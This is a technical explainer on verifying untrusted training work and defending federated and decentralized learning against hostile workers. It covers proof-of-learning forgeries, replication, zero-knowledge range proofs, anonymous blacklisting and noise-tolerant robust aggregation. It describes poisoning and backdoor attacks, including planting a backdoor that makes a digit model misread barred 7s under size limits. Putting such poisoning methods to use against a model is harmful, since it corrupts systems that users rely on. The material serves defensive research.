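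A few months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented attacks that produce a history that passes the check without doing the training. The attacker must be able to alter the training data, which the original proposal allowed. To fake a step from 0.3 to 10 in the one-parameter model, the attacker keeps $x=2$ and works backwards to $y=49.1$. The prediction is still 0.6, the error is −48.5 and the gradient is −97, so an honest rerun gives exactly 10. An attacker who can choose the data can therefore make up the checkpoints first and then find data to fit them.

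A verifier could defeat the early attacks on proof-of-learning by changing its settings. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) introduced attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. It concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

Even a sound version wouldn't suit phones, because the verifier needs the data to rerun a stretch of training, and federated learning is supposed to keep that data on the phone.

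### Giving the same task to two strangers

Volunteer computing projects have relied on anonymous participants' machines for decades. *BOINC* (2019) describes the software behind many of these projects, which checks the work by sending the same job to two unrelated computers and comparing the answers. If the answers disagree, it sends the job to a third computer.

Einstein@Home, which searches for signals from spinning stars, treats everything except its own servers as unreliable and possibly malicious. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), it accepts a result only when computers belonging to two different volunteers agree. This stops people from confirming their own results, unless they have two accounts.

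Honest computers can return slightly different results because they round numbers differently. *SETI@home* (2025) explains that the project, which looks for signals from other civilisations, allows for small differences when its servers compare results. BOINC can also send both copies of a job to computers of the same type, which should give identical answers. Doing every job twice wastes half the computing power, so BOINC gradually stops duplicating jobs for computers with a run of correct results, apart from occasional random checks.

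All of this works because the project owns the data. A radio recording isn't secret, so the server can send it to anyone. In federated learning, the only copy of Anna's messages is on her phone. The server would have to send her messages to a stranger to have a second phone repeat her phone's work.

The server could instead send her phone some public data and check the answer. But the phone would be able to distinguish the server's data from its own, so a hostile phone could process the server's data correctly and return a false result for its own. Random checks don't help much either if a phone takes part only once.

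### Language models trained on strangers' machines

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models over the internet on machines they don't control. These projects face the same doubts about computation as federated learning, but they can check much more because they train on text that everyone may see.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) improves on simple replication. A client gives the same training job to several companies and gets the correct result if at least one of them is honest. Suppose two companies disagree after 1,000 steps. Each has saved fingerprints of the model at 20 points, and the fingerprints match up to step 450 but differ at step 500. The companies rerun those 50 steps with more frequent fingerprints until they find the first step where they differ, and then the first operation within that step. A referee recomputes only that operation to see who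 is wrong.

Here, any rounding difference would look like cheating. If a computer keeps two significant digits, adding 0.04 to 1.0 twice leaves 1.0, but adding 0.04 to 0.04 first gives 0.08, and adding that to 1.0 gives 1.1. Arun and colleagues therefore make all machines add in the same order, which slowed a small Llama model by about 60%. Including the duplicated work, their method takes less than ten times the computation of ordinary training, compared with at least 10,000 times for the cryptographic proofs they considered. However, it requires the referee to have the training data.

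Other projects check samples of the work. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model that learned from answers generated on untrusted machines. Each machine commits to its calculations using a method called TOPLOC, and validators recheck a random selection up to 100 times faster than the machine produced them. The machines' operators are rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work, and they don't know which answers will be checked. In the tests in *TOPLOC* (2025), the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision without a false alarm. It covers text generation but not training.

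Anyone with enough hardware could join the project that trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain that a validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on small samples of text assigned to that participant and of other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant probably copied someone else's work or trained on the wrong data, and gets a negative score. The validator can make this comparison only because it knows which text was assigned and has a copy, which it would not have for the data on a phone.

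The Pluralis-8B project, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), relied more on checking machines before they joined. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. A central gatekeeper verified that each machine ran an unmodified copy of the software and gave it a short-lived credential, which the operator could decline to renew. But *Agora* acknowledges that once a machine has joined, the operator cannot directly confirm that it is doing its work. Public data makes it possible to recompute that work, but a project still needs the computing power to do so.

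### Correct computation on false data

A proof of computation connects an update to some data. Let $u$ be the update, $w$ the model the worker received, $F$ the prescribed training program and $c$ the worker's commitment. The proof establishes that

$$\text{there is a dataset } D \text{ with } c=\mathrm{Commit}(D)\text{ and }u=F(w,D).$$

Nothing in this statement refers to the world outside the computer. It would hold just as well if $D$ were a list of random words. The example with $y=49.1$ satisfied all four equations, so the worker could have given a valid proof for it. Faster proofs or better hardware wouldn't change this, because the missing fact isn't part of the calculation.

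A phone's owner could spend an evening typing nonsense into the keyboard to spoil its suggestions. Even if the phone and app are genuine, and the prescribed program starts from the right model, uses the right settings and makes all five passes, the update would still teach the model nonsense. Sentinel would find nothing wrong with the log, VerifiableFL's records would match and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid.

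Starting the check earlier, by having the keyboard sign each sentence as someone types it, would stop an attacker from loading a file of invented sentences. It wouldn't stop our saboteur, who typed the nonsense by hand, or a room full of people doing the same on genuine phones. Devices with sensors have the same limitation. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) reports strong protection against poisoning on very small devices, with modest overhead, but its system can't detect whether someone is holding a lighter next to the thermometer.

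A program could also check that the data obey some rule. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a model's provider commits to its training data and auditors can later ask for proven answers to questions about the data. In the one-parameter model, a rule that $x$ must be between 0 and 2 and $y$ between 0 and 1 would exclude 49.1, and no permitted example could raise the parameter above about 0.38. Rules like this limit the damage, but a liar can still submit plausible false data. A filter for gibberish would catch the saboteur's random words but miss fluent sentences full of invented facts. It might also reject honest text written in a rare dialect.

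It isn't even clear what it means for keyboard data to be "true". A hospital record that says a patient survived is either right or wrong, but a typed sentence is training data whether or not it is sensible. The operator wants text that people meant to write. A toddler, a poet and a saboteur might all type the same words, and nothing on the phone would show which of them did.

The best available evidence for facts about the world comes from witnesses, such as the certifiers who sign workers' data in AnoFel. A laboratory that performed a blood test can vouch for the result, which no proof of training can verify. This replaces trust in the worker with trust in the laboratory, which is often an improvement, but private messages have no such witness.

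Guarantees about computation are still useful because they prevent the more powerful form of poisoning, in which a worker makes up its updates. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, made-up updates did more damage than false data from ten times as many workers. A worker that has to prove its computation can send only updates that some permitted data would produce.

### If the server does the training

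Google's newer system trains the model in the server's TEEs instead of on phones, so a phone can't run the wrong training program, start from an old model or skip four passes.

A saboteur who spends an evening typing nonsense has the same effect as before, because the phone uploads the sentences and the program trains on them correctly. An attacker with an altered phone could even upload sentences that nobody had typed. The operator therefore still needs to know that uploads come from genuine devices and that one person isn't behind thousands of them.

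The program inside the TEE can read the data, which a server in ordinary federated learning can't. It could, for example, discard a sentence that 1,000 phones uploaded word for word, or limit how much any phone contributes. These are still rules about what data look like, so someone careful could make up data that satisfy them.

The table shows which of the five claims each method establishes, assuming that its hardware or cryptography works as intended.

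| Method | Genuine device | Prescribed program | Right model and settings | All the work | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | Yes | Indirectly, before training | No | No | No |
| Sentinel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only unchanged during training |
| VerifiableFL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only unchanged and filtered |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only matching the commitment |
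| Proof of a model's accuracy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Proof-of-learning | No | Attackers can fake it | Attackers can fake it | Attackers can fake it | No |
| Replication | No | Yes, if the machines don't collude | Yes, if the machines don't collude | Yes, if the machines don't collude | The project supplies the data |
| Training in the server's TEEs | Still needs a check | The server runs it | The server sets them | The server does it | No |

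## Checking updates the server may not see, from workers it may not name

In an earlier example, the server could reject a report of −43 because the other three workers had reported 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With secure aggregation, it would see only the total, −40, and could not work out the median from that. Even if the operator discovered the cheating, an anonymous worker could return in the next round under a new name. If the reports were visible but contained noise for differential privacy, a false one would be harder to spot.

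General-purpose cryptography can in principle calculate a median, or any other robust rule, on hidden updates. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) reject this approach for federated learning because of its prohibitive overhead. Calculating a median requires many comparisons between secret numbers, whereas a total requires only addition. Researchers have therefore tried to give the server more limited tools: a separate check on each hidden update, a way to exclude cheats without naming them, or a blurred view of all the updates.

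### Proving that a hidden update is small

In input validation, a worker proves that its masked update obeys a stated rule, usually a limit on its size. The worker first publishes a commitment to the update. RoFL and ACORN, a similar system, use Pedersen commitments, which the server can add up without opening.

In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 2, 3 and 23. To commit to a value $v$, a worker picks a random number $r$ and publishes the remainder when $2^v\times3^r$ is divided by 23. If $v=2$ and $r=1$, the remainder is 12. The server can't tell what $v$ is, because $v=5$ and $r=2$ also give 12. With numbers this small, the worker could later pretend to have committed to 5, but with the sizes used in practice, nobody knows a feasible way to find a second pair that gives the same remainder.

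Suppose another worker commits to 3 with $r=3$ and publishes 9. The server multiplies 12 by 9, takes the remainder, and gets 16. This is a commitment to 5, the sum of the two values, with $r=4$.

The worker then has to prove that the committed value is within the limit. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) does this with sums of squares. Suppose the permitted values are the whole numbers from 0 to 15. If an update has negative entries, the worker first adds a constant to them. A value $x$ is in this range exactly when $x(15-x)$ isn't negative, and then $4x(15-x)+1$ is always the sum of three squares. For $x=5$, it is 201, or $14^2+2^2+1^2$. For $x=20$, it is −399, which can't be a sum of squares. The worker proves in zero knowledge that it knows three whole numbers whose squares add up to $4x(15-x)+1$. A second, looser check ensures that no number is large enough to wrap around, since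 wrapping could make a negative result look positive.

A worker could still cheat with its mask. Suppose the third worker in the earlier masking example proves that its value, 9, is within the limit, but then adds 1,000 to its mask. The server's total becomes 1,021 instead of 21. Proving that it generated every mask correctly would take the worker far too much computation. Instead, RoFL and ACORN check that the masks have the right total. The workers' own masks in that example were 8, 3 and 13, and the pairwise masks cancel, so all the masks should add up to 24. The server can check this by combining commitments to the masks.

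### EIFFeL, RoFL and ACORN

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the workers check one another. Each worker splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the check, into secret shares for the other workers. Those workers run the check on their shares, and the server combines the results. The operator can choose any public rule that applies to a single update and can be written as additions and multiplications, so the check can cover much more than an update's size.

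Some of the workers checking the updates may be malicious, but the shares contain enough redundancy to expose false answers. In the earlier example, a worker hid 12 in the line $12+5x$. Suppose it gives five other workers the heights 17, 22, 27, 32 and 37. If one of them reports 40 instead of 32, the other four points still lie on a line, so the server can correct the error. The method works if fewer than about a third of the workers are malicious.

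In RoFL, the server checks the proofs itself. Each worker makes a separate commitment and proof for every number in its update, although it can compress the proofs. ACORN uses one short commitment for the whole update.

ACORN has two versions. In ACORN-detect, the server can tell that a worker has cheated but not which one, so it has to abandon the round. A single hostile worker could stop the training by cheating whenever the server picks it. In ACORN-robust, each pair of neighbouring workers also commits to the mask they share. If the commitments differ and one of the two workers is honest, the server can identify the cheater and leave out its update. This takes extra rounds of messages, and the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of workers. A later system, *Armadillo*, needs only a fixed number of rounds.

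The table compares the systems. Its data sizes come from Bell and colleagues and are for a model with 262,144 parameters and 1,000 workers, of whom 5% are malicious and 5% drop out. Each worker would send 0.7 MB without protection and 1.03 MB with masks alone.

| | EIFFeL | RoFL | ACORN-detect | ACORN-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the proofs | The other workers | The server | The server | The server |
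| Possible checks | Any suitable rule for one update | Size limits | Size limits | Size limits |
| Data sent by each worker | 240 GB | Over 51 MB | 1.03 MB | 1.35 MB |
| After a failed check | Continues without the update | Disputed | Abandons the round | Continues without the update |
| Privacy against a malicious server | Yes | Yes, according to its designers | Yes | Proved only for an honest-but-curious server |

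The EIFFeL figure is an extrapolation. EIFFeL's traffic grows with the square of the number of workers, so it suits small groups much better. With 100 workers, 10% of them hostile, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. The dispute about RoFL is over whether it can finish a round that contains a bad update. Lycklama and colleagues write that the server discards the update, but Bell and colleagues list RoFL as unable to finish the round.

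ACORN-robust also requires each worker to send more data as more workers are malicious or drop out, reaching 14 MB when a third are malicious and a third drop out. Computing time may be a bigger obstacle on phones. With ACORN-detect, a laptop needs up to 80 seconds to prove a limit on 250,000 numbers. At that rate, the same laptop would need about seven minutes per round for Google's early keyboard model, which had 1.4 million parameters.

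None of the three systems lets the server compare one worker's update with another's. Even EIFFeL's more flexible rules apply to one update at a time, so it can't run the median or Krum.

### Small updates in a harmful direction

A size limit restricts how far a worker can push the model, but not in which direction. In the four-worker example, a limit of 2 still let the hostile worker pull the average down from 1 to 0.25 by reporting −2, and the worker could have given a valid proof that this report was within the limit.

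Lycklama and colleagues tested how much limiting the size of updates matters for backdoors. One of their attacks made a model that recognizes handwritten digits read a 7 as a 1. Without a limit, a single hostile worker among the 30 in a round could plant this backdoor at once by making its update 30 times larger. A suitable limit stopped the attack, even when the worker adapted to it. The limit also stopped a worker that attacked in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary digits.

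A limit was much less effective when the target was rare. In another test, the hostile worker targeted only 7s written with a bar, as many Europeans write them. With the limit in place and the worker taking part in every round, the model misread half of these 7s after 75 rounds. In a test with photos, the model labelled half of the pictures of one airline's planes as trucks after 500 rounds. Backdoors for common images succeeded less than 10% of the time under the same limits.

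Many honest workers have ordinary 7s, so their updates quickly undo the damage there, but few have 7s with bars, so that damage lasts longer. The hostile worker can produce its update by running the normal program on falsely labelled pictures, although this sometimes works less well than inventing one. It can also make a common picture rare by adding a small pattern of pixels.

This is difficult to prevent without also stopping the model from learning honest examples that only a few people have. However, the attacker needs to take part repeatedly. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that this would require controlling more than 1% of workers in a large system, which could mean hundreds of thousands of phones. But a hospital that joins every round already takes part often enough.

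If the limit is too high, attacks succeed, and if it is too low, honest workers must shrink their updates, which slows training. Honest updates also get smaller as the model improves, so Lycklama and colleagues have workers report the sizes of their updates in each round, and they set the limit at 1.5 times the median. False reports can't move the median far unless about half the workers lie. The server learns the size of every update, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a minor loss of privacy.

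The server could also check the direction of updates if it had a reference to compare them with. In an earlier method called FLTrust, the server computes its own update by training on a small clean dataset, then gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction. If the server's update is (1, 0), an update of (0.6, 0.8) gets a score of 0.6, and (−1, 0) gets zero.

*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) also gives the server clean data, but keeps the workers' models encrypted. It uses functional encryption, which lets the server learn a chosen result from encrypted data without reading the rest. It needs only one server, which must be honest-but-curious, and at least two honest workers. The clean data may be the hardest requirement, because a keyboard company, for example, would need a sample of typing that represents all its users.

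### Banning a worker without knowing who it is

Once a check has identified a bad update, the server can leave it out of the total. Keeping its sender out of later rounds is harder if every worker uses a new name each time. Lu, Cui and Lu, in *WhiteCloak*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, add anonymous bans to ACORN:

1. A worker registers once with an issuer, which checks that it is a real and distinct participant. The issuer signs a commitment to the worker's ID number.
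2. In each round, the worker picks a random number and scrambles it with its ID to make a new credential. It sends the server the credential and the random number, but not the ID.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the issuer registered its ID, that the credential comes from this ID, and that the same ID did not produce any credential on the blacklist.
4. The server runs ACORN's checks on the masked update. If the update fails, the server removes it and records the credential and its random number.

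Suppose the scrambling rule is to raise the random number to the power of the ID and take the remainder after dividing by 23. A worker with ID 7 picks the random number 5 and gets the credential 17. Its update fails, so the server blacklists the pair (5, 17). In the next round, the worker picks 2 and gets 13, which looks unrelated to 17. But the worker now has to prove that its ID doesn't turn 5 into 17, and it can't. A worker with ID 3 turns 5 into 10, so it can give the proof. In the real system, the scrambling function and the IDs must make finding an ID by trial and error infeasible.

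WhiteCloak allows for mistakes by keeping several blacklists. A first offence puts a worker on the lowest list, each further offence moves it up, and only the highest list bans it. Bans can expire, and a worker can appeal by resubmitting its original proof for another check.

Removing a bad update is harder when workers reuse their mask secrets across rounds, as in Flamingo. The server has to find out which old credential belongs to those secrets, but linking it to the worker's current credential would break the worker's anonymity. In WhiteCloak, the worker makes a third credential and proves that it comes from the same ID as the old one, and that this ID isn't on the blacklist.

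With 500 workers, 25 blacklisted credentials and a model of 19,000 parameters, the slowest worker needed 8.01 seconds per round with WhiteCloak, compared with 6.59 seconds for ACORN. Lu and colleagues took ACORN's figures from its own paper, so they didn't test both systems on one machine. The 1.42 seconds that WhiteCloak added is more informative, and it hardly depends on the size of the model. With 818,000 parameters, WhiteCloak added 1.77 seconds to a round of almost nine minutes. However, the proofs take longer as the blacklist grows, and Lu and colleagues used a desktop computer rather than a phone.

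WhiteCloak therefore lets the server exclude cheating workers again, but only if, among other conditions, the server is honest-but-curious. A malicious server could declare honest workers guilty. Lu and colleagues sketch a shared record that workers could use to challenge the server's decisions, but leave the full design for later.

The system also depends on the issuer to keep out fake workers. As Douceur's argument suggests, someone with ten registered IDs could continue with nine after one was banned. The issuer records each worker's ID, and if it gave the IDs to the server, the server could repeat the scrambling for each one and find out who sent every update.

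WhiteCloak has the same gap as AnoFel's basic design. Each worker chooses its own random number, so one worker could choose ten different numbers and enter a single round as ten workers. Using the round number instead would fix this in both designs.

Finally, WhiteCloak bans only workers whose updates fail a check, so it would never have blacklisted the worker that slowly taught a model to misread 7s with bars.

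### Why noise helps a hostile worker

If workers add noise to their updates instead of masking them, the server can see every report and apply a robust rule. But the noise also makes hostile reports harder to detect. Suppose honest workers report values close to 1, so that a report of −1 stands out. If every worker adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, many honest reports fall between −3 and 5, and −1 looks ordinary. Over many rounds the honest workers' noise largely cancels, but hostile workers can push the result in the same direction every time.

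Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, showed that this undermines the usual proofs for robust rules. Many of those proofs require honest gradients to vary little compared with their average:

$$c^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g-\bar g\rVert^2<\lVert\bar g\rVert^2.$$

Here $g$ is an honest worker's noisy gradient, $\bar g$ is its average value, and $c$ depends on the aggregation rule and the number of hostile workers. As the model approaches its best setting, the right side shrinks towards zero, but the left side doesn't because the workers keep adding noise. So no rule can meet the condition throughout training, however little noise they add.

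Large models make this worse because every parameter gets its own noise. Guerraoui and colleagues trained a 79,510-parameter model to classify pictures of clothing and limited each gradient to a length of 2. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ per round, 60,000 training pictures and batches of 50, their formula gives noise with a typical length of about 12, at least six times the length of the gradient it hides.

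Larger batches help because each example has less influence on the average, so protecting it takes less noise. With batches of 1,000, the same formula gives a length of about 1.7. This fits the experiments, where workers in the more difficult settings needed batches of at least 1,000 to reach the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with batches of about 50. That could rule out phones, since Google's early keyboard model had an average of only 400 sentences per user.

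In the hardest test, six of the 15 workers were hostile and $\varepsilon$ was 0.05. Even with batches of 1,500, accuracy stayed well below 60%. Accuracy was close to 80% with noise but no attackers, and about 84% with neither.

The failed condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so the theorem doesn't show that training must fail. Some models did reasonably well even when they violated a weaker version of the condition. Still, privacy, robustness and accuracy trade off against one another. More noise improves privacy but makes attacks easier to hide, and a stricter rule for filtering out attacks may also discard honest reports that happened to get a lot of noise.

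### CafCor: noise that mostly cancels

CafCor, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on untrusted participants, adds noise to try to hide individual updates while leaving enough information for the robust rule to work. Like the pairwise masks in secure aggregation, the noise comes from seeds that pairs of workers share, and it cancels when the updates are summed.

Suppose three workers hold 5, 7 and 9. Each pair shares a noise value, which the lower-numbered worker adds and the other subtracts. The values are 2 for workers 1 and 2, −1 for workers 1 and 3, and 3 for workers 2 and 3. The workers send 6, 8 and 7, which still add up to 21. Unlike a mask, this noise is limited in size, so a report of −43,000 would still look suspicious. Each worker also adds a little independent noise, which remains in the total and protects the finished model.

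In the earlier comparison with 1,000 workers, the total contained noise of $s$ with a trusted server and about $32s$ with independent noise. With CafCor, each worker's message contains somewhat more noise than $s$, but most of that noise is shared and cancels when every worker is honest and takes part, leaving only about $s$ in the total.

The server combines the reports with a new rule called CAF. CAF finds the direction in which the reports vary most and lowers the weight of those furthest from the average in that direction, setting the furthest report's weight to zero. It repeats this until the total weight falls below $n-2f$, where $n$ is the number of workers and $f$ is the largest number that may be hostile. Then it returns the average from the step where the reports varied least.

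In the earlier example with seven workers, five honest ones reported values between 0.9 and 1.1, and two hostile ones sent −10 and −65. CAF first removes −65 and slightly reduces the other weights, which moves the average from −10 to −0.90. It then removes −10, and the average becomes 1.00. The next step brings the total weight below three, so the server stops and returns 1.00.

Allouah and colleagues needed a new rule, CAF, because the guarantees for the median and trimmed mean depend on the total variance over all parameters. CAF's guarantee depends only on the variance in the direction where it is largest. If the noise has a variance of 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the total is 10,000, but the variance in any one direction is still 0.01.

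### CafCor's error bound

For a loss shaped like a bowl, the excess loss that remains after enough rounds is at most proportional to

$$\frac{(f+1)\,C^2d\log(1/\delta)}{n^2\varepsilon^2}+\frac{f\,C^2\log(1/\delta)}{n\varepsilon^2}+\frac{f}{n}G^2.$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $C$ is the limit on each gradient's length, and $G$ measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ. This holds even if all $f$ hostile workers give their seeds to the server.

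The $(f+1)C^2d\log(1/\delta)/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ term is the error due to noise, which grows with the model's dimension $d$. The 1 in $f+1$ comes from the independent noise. The $f$ arises because each hostile worker shares noise with all the honest ones, and this noise doesn't cancel if the hostile worker sends something else or the server discards its report.

The middle term, $fC^2\log(1/\delta)/(n\varepsilon^2)$, measures how much more harm attackers can do because of the noise, and it does not depend on the size of the model. It is smaller than the term with $d$ when the model has more parameters than there are workers, as is usual. The last term, $fG^2/n$, remains even without noise, because a hostile worker can imitate an honest one with unusual data.

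For large models, privacy adds an error of about $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ with a trusted server, and about $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ when every worker adds independent noise. With 100 workers, independent noise therefore adds 100 times as much error as using a trusted server. CafCor adds about six times the trusted-server error when five workers are hostile, and 11 times when ten are, ignoring constant factors.

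Adding more workers doesn't close the gap between CafCor and a trusted server if the same share of them is hostile. With 10% hostile, CafCor's error is about a tenth of the error with independent noise, however many workers there are. With 10,000 workers, it would be about 1,000 times the error with a trusted server. CafCor comes close to a trusted server only when the number of hostile workers stays small.

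### CafCor's experiments and assumptions

Allouah and colleagues tested CafCor with 100 workers, five of them hostile, on images of handwritten digits and clothing. When the hostile workers kept their seeds from the server, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on digits and 72% on clothing, the same as with a trusted server and no attackers. When the hostile workers shared their seeds, accuracy fell by eight percentage points on digits and barely changed on clothing. Training with independent noise reached only about 30% accuracy.

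However, the privacy guarantee in these tests was extremely weak, with $\varepsilon$ between 26 and 28 for digits and almost 40 for clothing. At 26.4, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 290 billion. Even if an insurer had only a one in a million chance of wrongly concluding that Anna took part, the formal guarantee would allow it to reach that conclusion every time she did. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 26.4 to 1 would make both noise terms in the error bound about 700 times larger. The experiments show that CafCor uses noise much more efficiently than methods that add independent noise, but they don't show that it can train an accurate model with strong privacy.

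The honest workers in those tests also had similar data. A separate comparison of robust rules used honest workers with differing data and a trusted server that handled privacy. Against workers that swapped labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, while the median, trimmed mean and geometric median reached little more than 50% at best.

CafCor assumes an honest-but-curious server and a majority of honest workers. If hostile workers give the server their seeds, it can subtract the noise they share with honest workers. If even one hostile worker keeps its seeds secret, the honest workers can leave out their independent noise, because the noise they share with that worker serves the same purpose. But they would have to know in advance that that worker wouldn't collude with the server.

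Invented workers are a more serious problem. If the operator controls every other worker in a round, it knows all the seeds that the one real worker shares, so only that worker's small amount of independent noise remains to hide its update.

Dropouts also leave noise behind, because the noise that would have cancelled it is missing. Losing 10% of 1,000 workers would raise the noise in the total from about $s$ to $9.5s$. Workers also send running averages of their gradients, so they have to take part repeatedly. CafCor would therefore suit hospitals that all join every round much better than it would suit anonymous phones.
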